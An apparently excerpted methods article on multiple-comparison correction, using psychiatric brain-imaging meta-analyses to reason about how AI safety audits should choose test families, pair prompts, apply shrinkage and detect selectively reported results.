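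For each pair of disorders, the researchers calculated the correlation between the two lists. A high correlation means the measures most reduced in one disorder also tend to be the most reduced in the other, though the size of the reductions can differ. The average effect was −0.22 in schizophrenia and −0.018 in depression, a twelvefold difference, yet the two lists were significantly correlated.

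Seven disorders make 21 pairs. The Bonferroni threshold was 0.00227, which is 0.05 divided by 22, so the researchers probably counted one further test. Eight pairs had p-values below this threshold. The highest correlation, 0.81, was between schizophrenia and bipolar disorder. Five other pairs had p-values below 0.05 but above the corrected threshold. One of these was depression and ADHD, with a correlation of −0.33 and a p-value of 0.004.

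The p-values are probably too small, because the 75 measures are not independent. *The effect of spherical projection on spin tests for brain maps* explains that neighbouring brain areas tend to be more alike than distant ones. If a disorder thins one area of the frontal lobe, it will probably thin the areas next to it, so those areas add less new evidence than an ordinary significance test assumes. *Generation of surrogate brain maps preserving spatial autocorrelation* warns that this dependence between neighbouring areas makes chance similarities between brain maps look like real relationships.

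A correlation of 0.40 between two lists of 75 independent values has a p-value of about 0.0004, well below the Bonferroni threshold. If the 75 values held only as much information as 25 independent ones, the p-value would be about 0.05, and the correlation would have to reach about 0.58 instead of 0.35 to pass. Bonferroni's method corrects for the number of pairs but not for dependence among the values. The similarity of schizophrenia and bipolar disorder is more secure, since a correlation of 0.81 would pass even with 15 independent values.

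One remedy is a spin test, which rotates a map around the surface of the brain many times and recalculates the correlation after each rotation. Neighbouring areas stay together, so the rotated maps show how large a correlation can arise by chance between equally smooth maps. The researchers couldn't use this method because their lists combined two maps of the same cortex, thickness and surface area, so they shuffled the values at random instead. Shuffling separates neighbours, so it probably understates how often large correlations arise by chance, and the researchers caution that their p-values may be too low.

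Shared controls could also raise the correlations. If two working groups used the same controls, and those controls happened to have large hippocampi, both disorders would seem to involve a small hippocampus. The researchers had only summary results, so they couldn't check for this.

Across 21 pairs of disorders, similarity in brain differences correlated with similarity in genetic risk (correlation 0.44, p = 0.049). This is weak evidence, because the p-value would not meet the threshold of 0.00227 and the pairs reuse the same seven disorders.

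### Differences that disorders share

Boedhoe and colleagues looked for particular regions that differ from controls in more than one disorder, rather than correlating whole patterns. They pooled individual measurements from 151 cohorts, covering 2,271 people with ADHD, 1,777 with autism, 2,323 with OCD and 5,827 controls. They analysed children, adolescents and adults separately, and within each age group they applied BH at 5% to volumes, thicknesses and surface areas separately.

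No region differed from controls in all three disorders (ADHD, autism and OCD), and no difference shared by two disorders remained significant in both after correction. For example, adults with OCD and adults with autism both had a smaller hippocampus than controls, but only the OCD result was significant after correction. Children with ADHD and children with autism also shared some differences before correction, possibly including a smaller amygdala.

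These results don't show that the disorders have nothing in common. To count as shared, a difference has to be significant in each disorder separately, which becomes less likely with every disorder added. Suppose a region really is smaller by 0.1 standard deviations in all three disorders, and the participants are divided evenly among the three age groups. In any one age group, each disorder would then have roughly a 60% chance of a significant result, but the chance of all three being significant would be only about 30%. Correcting for multiple tests lowers that chance further. Showing that a shared difference is absent, or too small to matter, would require an equivalence test.

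Two earlier meta-analyses of published studies had reported shared differences in the frontal lobe, one for ADHD and OCD and the other for autism and OCD. Boedhoe and colleagues didn't find these differences, and suggest reporting bias in the published studies as one possible explanation. Another is that their method averages over whole regions, which can hide a small local difference.

A later ENIGMA study did find shared differences. Townend, Staginnus and colleagues (2025), in *Shared and distinct alterations in brain structure of youth*, compared 4,037 young people with ADHD, conduct disorder, anxiety disorders or depression with 4,743 controls. They preregistered the project and analysed everyone aged 4 to 21 together, which gave them more power than splitting the sample by age. All four disorders were associated with smaller amygdala volume and with smaller surface area in three cortical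 regions, including the insula. The effects in these regions ranged from −0.07 to −0.24.

Finding the same difference in all four disorders supports a shared difference much more strongly than failing to find it counts against one. If a region differed in none of the disorders and the tests were independent, the chance of four significant results in the same direction would be less than one in a million. Shared controls make the true chance somewhat higher, but luck is still unlikely. A bias that affects all four patient groups is a more plausible explanation. The amygdala result survived adjustment for medication but not for IQ.

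The same reasoning applies to a table comparing AI models. Requiring every model to show a significant weakness in the same harm category protects well against false claims of a common weakness, but it will miss many real ones.

Claims that a difference is specific to one disorder need even more caution. Townend and colleagues call a difference specific if it is significant in one disorder and not in the others. With their sample sizes, an effect of −0.08 would have a p-value of about 0.01 in ADHD, which had 1,317 patients, and about 0.09 in depression, which had 504. The effect would be labelled specific to ADHD even though it was the same in both disorders. Comparing the two patient groups directly would avoid this mistake. Townend and colleagues also made such comparisons and found no region where one disorder differed from controls and from all three other disorders. After adjustment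 for medication, only 42% of the disorder-specific differences remained significant, though some may have lost significance because many participants had no medication data.

Hettwer, Saberi and colleagues reported a similar overlap with a different method in *Lifespan brain structural variation reveals shared organization across mental health conditions* (August 2026). They estimated the typical brain for each age from 11,998 people, then measured how far each of 10,135 other people with one of six diagnoses departed from it. The departures overlapped substantially across diagnoses.

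### Comparisons based on published activation studies

Researchers who compare brain activity across disorders usually have to rely on what individual teams chose to publish. *Addressing reverse inference in psychiatric neuroimaging* (Sprooten, Rasgon and colleagues, 2017) collected the reported peaks from 537 studies in which patients and controls performed a task in the scanner. The studies included 21,427 participants and covered schizophrenia, bipolar disorder, depression, anxiety disorders and OCD.

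When Sprooten and colleagues used all the studies, results in the amygdala and the caudate nucleus depended on the diagnosis. When they used only studies that had searched the whole brain, diagnosis had no significant effect anywhere. This is probably because many of the other studies searched only regions that researchers already suspected were involved. If anxiety researchers test the amygdala more often than schizophrenia researchers do, the amygdala will appear more often in the results for anxiety, even if it is equally involved in both disorders. Using fewer studies also lowers power, so the whole-brain analysis may also have missed some real differences.

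Boisvert, Dugré and Potvin (2024), in *Patterns of abnormal activations in severe mental disorders*, used only whole-brain results. They grouped 762 comparisons from 566 studies of schizophrenia, bipolar disorder and depression by the similarity of their activation maps, regardless of task or diagnosis. They then ran ALE within each of the five main groups, controlling cluster-level FWER at 5%.

Their main threshold for differences between the diagnoses, however, was an uncorrected 0.05, with FDR-corrected results in a supplement. They acknowledge that some of the differences didn't survive correction. Two of the five networks differed significantly between diagnoses, one linked to reward (p = 0.003) and one linked to cognition (p = 0.039). Applying BH to the five network p-values would keep only the reward network, because the limit at the second rank is 0.02. Yet the abstract describes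 the cognitive network as more impaired in schizophrenia and doesn't mention that the threshold was uncorrected.

Multiple-comparison correction can't recover results that the original studies didn't report, and Boisvert and colleagues acknowledge that ALE ignores negative results. In ENIGMA, by contrast, a cohort with no difference in the putamen pulls the average towards zero.

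## Which AI safety results to test together

Every correction for multiple tests needs a family, and AI audits offer several. Suppose an auditor tests 20 models in 10 harm categories and asks of each of the 200 cells whether the failure rate exceeds some limit. One cell, such as a particular model's result on fraud, could belong to any of these families:

| Family | Tests | Bonferroni limit at 5% |
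|---|---|---|
| All categories for that model's release | 10 | 0.005 |
| All models in that harm category | 20 | 0.0025 |
| Every cell in the paper | 200 | 0.00025 |

A p-value of 0.001 counts as a finding in the first two families but not in the third. The auditor could also define the family by the decision the results will inform, so its size would depend on that decision.

### What researchers do now

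*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) treats all its comparisons as one family, because the FDR is a property of the entire set of comparisons that a paper reports. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to change its answer to match what the user seems to believe. The researchers trained five small models with rewards meant to reduce it, and also trained one of them with older methods for comparison. Across 26 training runs, they made 166 comparisons of a model before and after training. BH at 5% flagged the 77 comparisons with p-values up to 0.0228.

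The guarantee covers the list of 77 as a whole, but many readers will care about a smaller part of it. For Qwen3-4B, one of the five models, two of seven measures from multi-turn conversations improved significantly. If those seven measures were tested as their own family, the limit at the second rank would be 0.0143, compared with 0.0232 at rank 77 of 166. Even with the 5% guarantee, the false positives could still be concentrated in the models that responded least to training.

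All 166 tests could detect only improvement. One reward setting made the reference model change its answers under pressure 24 percentage points more often and lowered its accuracy under pressure by 29 points. No test in the family could detect this deterioration, although a safety auditor would want to know about it first.

*Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (Contreras, 2025) scored 20 commercial models on 226 prompts in 10 safety domains, such as self-harm and privacy. Average scores ranged from 86.2% safe for Claude Haiku 3.5 to 52.4% for Command R. An analysis of variance, a single test of whether any of the 20 averages differ, gave a p-value of 0.04. Contreras then compared all 190 pairs with Tukey's test, which controls the FWER over all pairs, and found no significant difference between any two models.

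Some researchers use smaller families of tests. In *Reward Auditor*, Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, under ten kinds of disturbance, such as typing errors in the prompt. For each model, they controlled the FDR across the ten tests with a version of BH that takes groups of tests into account. They declare a weakness only if the result is significant and the estimated effect exceeds a margin that the user sets.

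Not everyone accepts the need for a wider family. *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (2026) argues that each reported hypothesis has its own error rate. On this view, the FWER matters for the joint claim that at least one of several null hypotheses is false, so an auditor who claims only that a model fails too often on fraud doesn't need to correct for the other nine categories. That is right if the auditor chose fraud in advance. But if the auditor tested ten categories and wrote about fraud because it had the worst result, the ordinary p-value is misleading for the same reason as in the 41 brain meta-analyses.

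Lazic (2021) points out in *Why multiple hypothesis test corrections provide poor control of false positives* that, in practice, researchers can choose the error rate, the tests to include and the correction method, so the stated guarantee often doesn't apply to what they did.

None of these papers gives a general rule for AI audits. The principle from brain maps is that researchers should control errors for the unit they make claims about. This suggests that the family in an audit should contain every test that could have led to the same decision. Suppose a developer will delay a release if any of ten categories shows a problem. A false positive in any category would cause a delay, so the ten tests form a family and the developer should control the FWER. If a team uses the 200-cell table to choose where to investigate further, all 200 cells form the family, and the FDR is more suitable.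 A customer who has already narrowed the choice to two models and cares about one category needs only one test. The rule works only if people write down the decision before they see the results.

A family can also be much smaller if it includes only the comparisons needed for a specific decision. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) describes a grid of eight models and five prompts, with 40 combinations and 780 pairs to compare. The Bonferroni limit for all the pairs is 0.000064. If the developer only needs to know which combinations differ from the one now in use, there are 39 comparisons and the limit is 0.0013.

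### How the choice of family can be exploited

Adding undisputed rows to Ioannidis's table made a weak result pass BH, and an auditor could use the same effect deliberately. Suppose the smallest p-value among 20 tests is 0.012, which is above its limit of 0.0025. If the auditor adds 30 comparisons with obvious outcomes, such as comparing the models to versions without safeguards, 0.012 moves to rank 31 of 50, where the limit is 0.031, and the result passes.

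This can happen unintentionally. In the four scenarios shown earlier for the models VA, VA min and SA, the p-values for VA against VA min were 0.016 (payroll deduction), 0.064, 0.338 and 0.499. BH flags none of them when these four comparisons form the family, where the limit for the smallest p-value is 0.0125. The same scenarios also give eight comparisons with SA, which failed far more often than the other two models. In a family of all twelve, 0.016 has rank nine and a limit of 0.0375, so the payroll deduction difference becomes significant.

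A developer can exploit Bonferroni in the opposite direction by adding categories in which the model has no problem. Suppose a test has an 80% chance of detecting a real harm in a table of 10 categories. Adding 30 harmless categories lowers that chance to 66%, and adding 90 instead lowers it to 57%. The longer table would look like a more thorough audit. BH is vulnerable to the same tactic when few of the effects are real.

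A family of tests can also give misleading results when nobody has manipulated it. Efron (2008), in *Simultaneous inference*, analysed brain scans of six children with dyslexia and six without. BH at 10% flagged 198 of the 15,443 voxels, nine of them in the back half of the brain. Applied to each half separately, BH flagged 281 voxels in the front and none in the back. Chance alone would produce about ten voxels that extreme in the back half, so there is no evidence that any of the nine is real. They passed in the combined analysis because the many strong results in the front made the shared threshold more lenient, though including the back half still made that threshold too strict for the front.

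Efron's formula for the false discovery rate in one part of a family, here called A, is

FDR in A = FDR overall × (A's share of equally extreme null results) / (A's share of all equally extreme results)

For the back half, the first share is about a half and the second is 9/198, or 4.5%. An overall FDR of 10% then gives an estimate of about 110% for the back half, so all nine findings there could be false. An AI audit could have the same problem if it combined a category in which most models fail with one in which few do. The 5% might hold for the whole list even if most of the findings in the safer category were false.

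Splitting a family of tests usually has little effect on the FDR. If at most about 10% of the findings in each of two long lists are false, the same is true of the combined list. The overall FWER does rise, because each additional family adds another chance of a false positive. Splitting tests into very small families can also raise the FDR. If an auditor applies BH at 5% separately to 20 harm categories, none of which has a real problem, one category on average will still contain a false finding.

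### Why AI results depend on one another

Cells in an AI results table share several sources of error. Models usually answer the same prompts, so an unusually hard set makes all of them look worse. One judge model often scores every answer, and if it is too lenient about medical advice, every model looks safer in that category. Models trained from the same base model may inherit the same weaknesses, so ten related models that fail on fraud are weaker evidence of a general problem than ten unrelated ones.

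Comparisons can also share a baseline model. Mytsyk and colleagues compared several versions of one small model with the original, which changed its answer under pressure on about 23% of 100 test questions, with a standard error of about four percentage points. If that figure were four points too high by chance, every version would appear to have improved by four points more than it really had.

This dependence is positive, the kind BH tolerates, as Mytsyk and colleagues note. But comparisons among several models can also be negatively related. If model B happens to score badly, the data will exaggerate A's lead over B and understate B's lead over C. So the proof that BH controls the false discovery rate doesn't clearly cover a table of all pairs.

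### Standard errors for shared and related prompts

When two models answer the same prompts, an auditor can compare them prompt by prompt, which removes the effect of some prompts being harder than others. If *d* is the difference between the two models' scores on a prompt and there are *n* prompts, the standard error of the average difference is

SE = √(Var(*d*) / *n*)

Suppose models A and B answer the same 500 prompts. A fails on 50, B fails on 30, and both fail on 25. If the auditor treats the two sets of answers as independent, the difference of four percentage points in failure rate has a standard error of 1.7 points and a p-value of 0.02. A paired test gives a standard error of 1.1 points and a p-value of 0.0002. If this is one of 15 comparisons, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.0033, and only the paired test would detect the difference.

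Pairing also changes the result for Contreras's 20 models. All of them were tested on the same ten domains, and average scores ranged from 95.7% for misinformation to 24.3% for privacy and impersonation. These differences between domains account for 64% of the variation in the 200 scores, but the test that compared the models treated them as noise. Contreras also reports a test that compares the domains, and the two published results are enough to redo the analysis with the models paired by domain. The F statistic, which compares the variation between models with the remaining noise, rises from 1.68 to about 6.4, and its p-value falls from 0.04 to far below one in a million.

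Pairing also changes the result of Tukey's test. In the original analysis, two models had to differ by about 41 percentage points for the difference to be significant, and the largest gap was 34 points. With pairing, about 21 points would be enough, and roughly 30 of the 190 pairs differ by more than that. Contreras attributes the lack of significant pairs to the small sample, but the unpaired analysis contributed at least as much.

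How much pairing helps depends on how similarly the models respond to each prompt. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six models on 1,497 general-knowledge and reasoning questions. Before correction, five of the 15 pairs of models differed significantly, in both paired and unpaired tests. Three of the five remained significant after Bonferroni or Holm correction. In another reasonable analysis, one of those three was no longer significant, with a p-value of 0.0034 against a threshold of 0.0033.

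Mandujano Reyes also simulated four equally good models on 400 shared questions. The six uncorrected pairwise comparisons produced at least one false positive 19% of the time, less than the 26% expected from independent tests, because each model appears in three of the six pairs. Bonferroni correction reduced the rate to 4.2%.

Related prompts have the opposite effect from pairing, because they contain less information than their number suggests. An auditor might write 50 basic requests and rephrase each one ten times. If a model refuses one version, it will probably refuse the others. A clustered standard error allows for this by adding the products of deviations within each cluster of related prompts:

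SE² (clustered) = SE² + (1/*n*²) × Σ (*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)(*s*ⱼ − *s̄*)

Here *s*ᵢ and *s*ⱼ are the scores on two different prompts in the same cluster, *s̄* is the overall average, and the sum covers every ordered pair within a cluster. If scores in the same cluster correlate at 0.3, the 500 prompts provide about as much information as 135 independent ones, and the true standard error is almost twice the simple one. In simulations by Mandujano Reyes, the clustered standard error was between 1.4 and 2.1 times the simple one.

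Correction for multiple tests can't compensate for an error of this size. Suppose an auditor tests ten categories at the Bonferroni threshold of 0.005, but the standard errors are half as large as they should be. Each true null then has a 16% chance of a false positive instead of 0.5%. If all ten categories are harmless and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is over 80%.

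### Corrections that make use of the dependence

The max-T method avoids some of the strictness of Bonferroni and Holm by estimating the overlap between tests from the data, much as cluster-level FWER does for brain maps:

1. The software calculates a test statistic, such as *t*, for every comparison.
2. It creates an artificial data set with no real differences, for example by setting all the models' averages equal and then drawing prompts at random with replacement. It keeps all the models' scores on a prompt together.
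3. It recalculates every statistic and records the largest.
4. After many repetitions, it flags the real statistics that exceed 95% of the recorded maxima.

For 41 copies of the same test, max-T lowers the threshold from Bonferroni's 3.23 standard errors to the ordinary 1.96. For all 190 pairwise comparisons of 20 models with equal and independent errors, it lowers the threshold only from 3.65 to 3.54. Romano–Wolf improves on max-T as Holm improves on Bonferroni, by calculating a new threshold for the remaining results after it flags the strongest ones. Westfall–Young is similar but shuffles the data instead of drawing new samples.

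Shaffer's procedure uses the logical relations between hypotheses instead of resampling. Suppose we compare models A, B and C in pairs, and the first test shows that A and B differ. C can't be equal to both, so at most one of the two remaining null hypotheses is true. The threshold for the next p-value is therefore 0.05, rather than the 0.025 that Holm's procedure would use.

Arawjo tested these methods in September 2026 while developing evalstats, a program for analysing AI evaluations. The simulations compared 3 to 20 models on 15 to 1,000 shared prompts. A second set of tests drew small samples from real benchmark results for three or five models. For answers scored as pass or fail, the results were:

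| Correction | FWER, simulated | Power, simulated | FWER, real data | Power, real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 2.3% | 21.0% | 2.0% | 12.0% |
| Holm | 2.3% | 21.9% | 2.0% | 13.4% |
| Shaffer | 2.3% | 22.8% | 2.0% | 15.1% |
| Max-T | 3.5% | 21.9% | 4.2% | 12.7% |
| Romano–Wolf | 3.5% | 22.8% | 4.2% | 14.3% |
| Westfall–Young | 4.6% | 22.9% | 3.8% | 14.4% |
| BH | 2.5% | 26.0% | 2.1% | 15.3% |

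Power here has a demanding definition: the chance that the truly best model differs significantly from every other model. Benjamini-Hochberg (BH) has the most power, but it limits the family-wise error rate (FWER) only when no models differ.

Power differs little among the other six corrections. Bonferroni's family-wise error rate (FWER) is already below 5%, partly because tests of pass-or-fail results produce false positives at less than their nominal rate in small samples. With 15 prompts, its simulated FWER was only 0.2%.

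Arawjo recommends Romano–Wolf for 30 or more prompts and Shaffer for fewer. Arawjo also recommends Shaffer if any model has fewer than five cases of the less common outcome, because resampling becomes unreliable when one outcome is rare. Failures are often rare in safety testing, so this exception can apply even to large tests, such as one where a model fails on three of 500 prompts.

The simulations cover comparisons between models on the same prompts. An auditor might instead test whether one model exceeds a limit in each of several harm categories. Holm's method still works for those tests, but Shaffer's logic doesn't apply, because exceeding the limit in one category implies nothing about the others.

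### Hierarchical models

A hierarchical model, the alternative that Gelman, Hill and Yajima prefer to a stricter threshold, assumes that the true failure rates vary around an average with variance τ². It moves each observed rate towards that average:

estimate = *w* × observed rate + (1 − *w*) × average, where *w* = τ² / (τ² + *v*)

As in a random-effects meta-analysis, *v* is the sampling variance. Cells with few prompts have a large *v*, so their estimates move further. This movement is called shrinkage, or partial pooling.

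Suppose a model's failure rates across harm categories average 5%, with a standard deviation τ of 2 percentage points, and it fails on 11 of 100 fraud prompts. At a failure rate of 5%, the sampling variance for 100 prompts is 4.75 squared percentage points, so *w* = 4 / (4 + 4.75) = 0.46. The estimate for fraud is then 0.46 × 11 + 0.54 × 5, about 7.7%. With 110 failures in 1,000 prompts, *w* would be 0.89 and the estimate 10.4%.

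*Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) uses a version for counts, the beta-binomial model. In the fraud example, this model has the same effect as adding about 118 imaginary prompts, including six failures, to the 100 real ones.

Shrinkage would remove the apparent strengths and weaknesses in the earlier example of 41 categories that differed only by chance. The observed rates vary no more than chance predicts, so the model would estimate τ² as close to zero and move all 41 estimates to about the true rate of 5%.

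*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), which presents a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, says that such a model needs no further correction for multiple comparisons because it estimates everything at once. Shrinkage makes false extremes less common, but it doesn't guarantee a particular FWER or FDR. It also assumes that the cells resemble one another. The framework is meant to work even with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation, where that assumption has the most influence. With 20 prompts in the fraud example, the average would get 86% of the weight.

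Auditors must also decide which average a statistical model should move scores towards, which is another choice of family. The highest score in Contreras's privacy domain was 45.5% safe, based on 22 prompts. Moving it towards the average for all domains, 73.2%, would raise it to about 49%, while moving it towards the privacy average, 24.3%, would lower it to about 32%. The privacy average is the more sensible choice, because privacy was difficult for every AI model and the highest of 20 scores probably owes something to luck.

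The main danger for a safety audit is that the model may treat a real hazard as noise. *Quasi-Bayesian Hierarchical Models* (2026) gives the exact condition under which shrinkage reduces the expected squared error. If θ is the true rate and μ the average, the condition is

(1 − *w*)²(θ − μ)² < (1 − *w*²)*v*

The left side is the bias that shrinkage introduces, and the right side is the random error it removes. In the fraud example with 100 prompts, shrinkage improves the estimate if the true rate is between about 2.5% and 10%, and worsens it outside that range.

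Suppose the true rate is 20%. The shrunken estimate would average about 12%, with a typical error of eight points, compared with four for the observed rate. If the developer's limit for release were 15%, the most dangerous category would usually appear to be within it, because the model pulls that category's estimate toward the low rates of the safe ones.

Auditors can reduce this risk by estimating τ from a table that includes the extreme category, which raises τ and shrinks the estimates less. With 40 categories, the estimate for a category with an observed rate of 20% would be about 15% instead of 12%. Auditors can also use a distribution that allows for occasional extreme values, or keep categories with catastrophic potential separate from the others. Testing 1,000 prompts instead of 100 would bring the average estimate to about 18%. Reporting the observed rate beside the shrunken one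 requires no extra data and lets readers see how much the model has changed it.

Hierarchical models can also describe differences between prompts. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST AI 800-3), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) used them to analyse the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks. The report separates benchmark accuracy (performance on a fixed set of questions) from generalised accuracy (performance on all questions of a similar kind). Generalised accuracy is more uncertain because another set of questions might have been easier or harder.

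The distinction affects which comparisons are significant. According to *New Report*, NIST's announcement of the publication, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. The statistical model gave narrower intervals for generalised accuracy than simple averages did, but it required more assumptions. All three benchmarks measure capabilities, and the assumptions may be harder to justify for safety prompts. People often write or select safety prompts because they make models fail, so it is less clear what larger set they represent.

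A hierarchical model can also produce estimates where the data provide almost no information. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) analyses nine AI agent benchmarks together, connecting them through the AI models and supporting software they share. It warns that if two groups of results have no such connection, any comparison between them comes only from the hierarchical model's assumptions. This is a serious limitation for the public record of AI evaluations, which covers only about 1% of the possible pairs of AI model and benchmark. Filling the gaps also assumes that the missing results would resemble the published ones, which is unlikely if developers left them out because they were bad.

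## Unreported and selected results in AI safety evaluation

As in brain imaging, correcting for multiple tests can't make up for unpublished results. A developer who publishes only favourable results can produce strong evidence of an improvement even when there was none.

Suppose a developer retrains a model to make it safer, but the retraining has no effect in any of 40 harm categories. The developer tests the old and new versions on 500 prompts per category, and both have a true failure rate of 10% in every category. By chance, the new version will do better in about 20 categories and worse in the rest. Each difference has a standard error of 1.9 percentage points, and the chance improvements average 0.8 standard errors. If the developer reports only those 20 categories, the failure rate will seem to have fallen by about 1.5 points. Pooling them gives a *z* of 0.8 × √20, or about 3.6, and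 a p-value of about 0.0004.

More prompts wouldn't help, because with 2,000 per category the apparent improvement and its standard error would both halve, and the pooled *z* would still be 3.6.

Correcting the published cells for multiple tests doesn't reveal the selection either. A two-sided p-value ignores the direction of a difference, so the 20 published p-values look just like those of 20 unselected true nulls. Bonferroni and BH would usually flag none of them, which is correct for each category taken separately. But the pooled result is misleading, and it would remain significant even after a Bonferroni correction for 40 tests.

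A reader who knows that 20 categories are missing could still underestimate the problem. If the reader assumes that those categories did not change, the pooled *z* falls only to 2.5, which is still significant. With the complete table, the pooled *z* would be near zero, because the missing categories got worse by about as much as the published ones improved.

### What the public record leaves out

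Nobody can count the results that developers never published, but the audit by Reuel and colleagues shows how little evidence outsiders have. For 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs in their corpus, only one party had reported results, so there was no second report to compare with the first.

Where several organisations had scored the same model on the same metric, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 cases (51.9%). The share is only 7.2% among all pairs with more than one reporting party, presumably because most of those parties had no metric in common. For example, three organisations' scores for GPT-5 on a set of mathematics problems ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, one organisation gave Llama 3.2 a score of 20.9% and another gave it 61.8%.

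The 5% threshold does not account for sampling error. If two organisations tested a model with a true score of 80% on separate sets of 200 questions, their results would differ by more than five points about a fifth of the time. Some of the other differences may arise because Reuel and colleagues' software grouped different tests together. The software matches different spellings of a benchmark's name to a single entry, and it was right for 77% of the 200 names checked. But a gap of 40 points on one benchmark is far too large to be sampling error, and anyone who can choose which of two such scores to quote can change the conclusion.

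Missing settings make selection harder to detect. Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of results lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test. For most benchmarks they looked for only two settings, the maximum answer length and the temperature, which controls how random the answers are. Tests of AI agents also needed a plan and limits for the run, and no agent result in the corpus included either. On 180 pairs that both a developer and an outside party reported, the developers gave none of the basic settings, while the outside parties gave 17% of them on average. If a report doesn't state the temperature, readers can't tell whether the developer tried five temperatures and published the best result.

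Developers were the only source for 0.8% of the results on safety benchmarks, compared with 15.1% for agent benchmarks. Safety benchmarks look better than others on this measure, but it covers only published results. If a developer tests a model for willingness to assist with fraud, finds a problem and publishes nothing, the table has an empty cell, just as it would if nobody had run the test.

Developers also publish model cards, which describe a model for the people who download it. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. About 75% had safety-specific fields in their documentation, but these often contained only general warnings and didn't describe a test procedure or any observed failures. Popular models had no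 more safety documentation than less popular ones.

### A reporting standard for dangerous capabilities

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a standard for reporting benchmark tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They consulted 23 experts from government, academia, civil society and AI companies. The standard has 28 criteria, and a report earns a full point, half a point or nothing on each. Several of the criteria make selection harder:

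- The report should state which scores would show that the model has or lacks a dangerous capability, and whether the evaluators set those scores before or after the test.
- If the evaluators used only part of a longer test, the report should give the size of the full test and explain how they chose the part.
- Each score should come with a measure of uncertainty and the number of runs.
- The report should give results under other important conditions, such as different safeguards or tools, or state that nobody tested them.
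- The report should describe what evidence would overturn its conclusions, and whether the evaluators registered those conditions in advance.

McCaslin and colleagues expect reports to give the highest score as well as the average. The highest score matters for a dangerous capability because a single very good answer may be enough to cause harm. But it rises with the number of runs. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 8 points, the best of three runs will be about 7 points above the average, and the best of ten about 12 points above it. Readers therefore can't compare two highest scores without knowing how many runs produced each.

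McCaslin and colleagues give examples of selection by AI companies. Some have reported results only for models with safeguards in place, which can understate how dangerous a model would be if someone bypassed the safeguards. In tests of general ability, companies have tried several variants of a model to do well on a particular benchmark, or compared their own model's scores with outdated scores for a competitor's model.

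STREAM would expose the missing 20 categories if all 40 belonged to one benchmark, because the developer would have to report using only half the test. It wouldn't expose them if each category were a separate benchmark, because the criteria apply only to evaluations that appear in a report, and none requires a list of every evaluation the developer ran. A developer could leave out the 20 unfavourable benchmarks and earn full marks on the rest. McCaslin and colleagues also emphasise that the standard measures reporting quality, so a bad test can still score well if it is well reported.

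Some details of these tests would be dangerous to publish. The standard lets developers withhold those details if they show them to an independent party, such as a government AI safety institute, and that party confirms in the report that it has seen them. The same arrangement could cover a complete list of evaluations.

### Brain-research checks applied to AI results

Meta-analysts have several checks for missing or selected findings in brain research. Applied to the 20 published categories in the example, they would typically give these results:

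| Check | Typical result for the 20 categories |
|---|---|
| Egger's regression | Can't be calculated if the standard errors are equal |
| Fail-safe N | 74 hidden results needed to overturn the finding |
| Excess significance test | One significant result, with 2.5 expected |
| Scatter between results (*Q*) | About 7, with 19 expected |

Egger's regression and trim-and-fill check for unreported results by comparing small studies with large ones. In brain research, a large study costs much more than a small one, so teams are less likely to leave it unpublished. AI evaluators can choose almost any number of prompts at little cost, and evaluations on the same benchmark usually use the same number, so there is usually no range of sizes to compare.

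When test sizes vary, the checks can raise false alarms. The standard error of a failure rate depends on the rate itself: with 100 prompts, it is 1.4 points at a failure rate of 2% and 4 points at 20%. High failure rates therefore come with large standard errors even if nobody has hidden any results, and Egger's regression could mistakenly indicate that results are missing. Smaller tests may also be harder. A red team, a group that tries to make a model misbehave, might write 50 very hard prompts by hand, while a program generates 5,000 easy ones. The small test would have a higher failure rate because its prompts are harder.

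Rosenthal's formula for the fail-safe N, the number of hidden results needed to overturn a finding, gives 74 because it assumes that those results average zero. Here they average 0.8 standard errors in the wrong direction, so nine would be enough. The formula's error is much larger than in Rosenthal's own setting because the developer selected results by direction, not significance.

The excess significance test misses the selection for the same reason. The 20 categories have an average *z* of 0.8. If that were the true effect in each category, each would have about a 13% chance of a significant result, and the expected number of significant results would be 2.5. The test detects only a number higher than expected, and this developer will have about one.

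Many AI reports couldn't be tested this way because they contain no significance tests to count. An auditor could calculate the missing p-values from failure rates and numbers of prompts, but reports often leave out the number of prompts. When results share prompts or judge models, a large count of significant results is also more likely to occur by chance than the test assumes.

Of the checks in the table, only *Q* would detect anything, and meta-analysts normally use it for another purpose. The 20 published results agree too closely because the developer has cut off half of the normal scatter. By chance alone, *Q* would be as low as 7 only about once in 200 tables. But a shared baseline model also has this effect, and real differences between categories would add scatter back. Low scatter is a reason to ask for the full table, but it doesn't prove that someone hid part of it.

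Brain-imaging researchers have usually gained from finding a difference, but in AI safety the incentive depends on who runs the test. A developer gains from finding no problem, while researchers who publish a new way to bypass a model's safeguards gain from a high success rate. If a meta-analysis combines both kinds of report, the two biases could partly cancel out, and a funnel plot could look symmetrical even though both groups left out results. An auditor should therefore check developers' reports and papers on attacks separately.

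In developers' reports, the warning sign would be too few significant problems, which is hard to detect in a small table. Suppose each test has 17% power to find a problem, the average that Ioannidis's data imply for brain-volume studies. Ten independent tests would then all find nothing 16% of the time even without selection, so that result would be unremarkable. For 20 tests the chance falls to 2%, which is low enough to raise suspicion if the auditor is right about the power.

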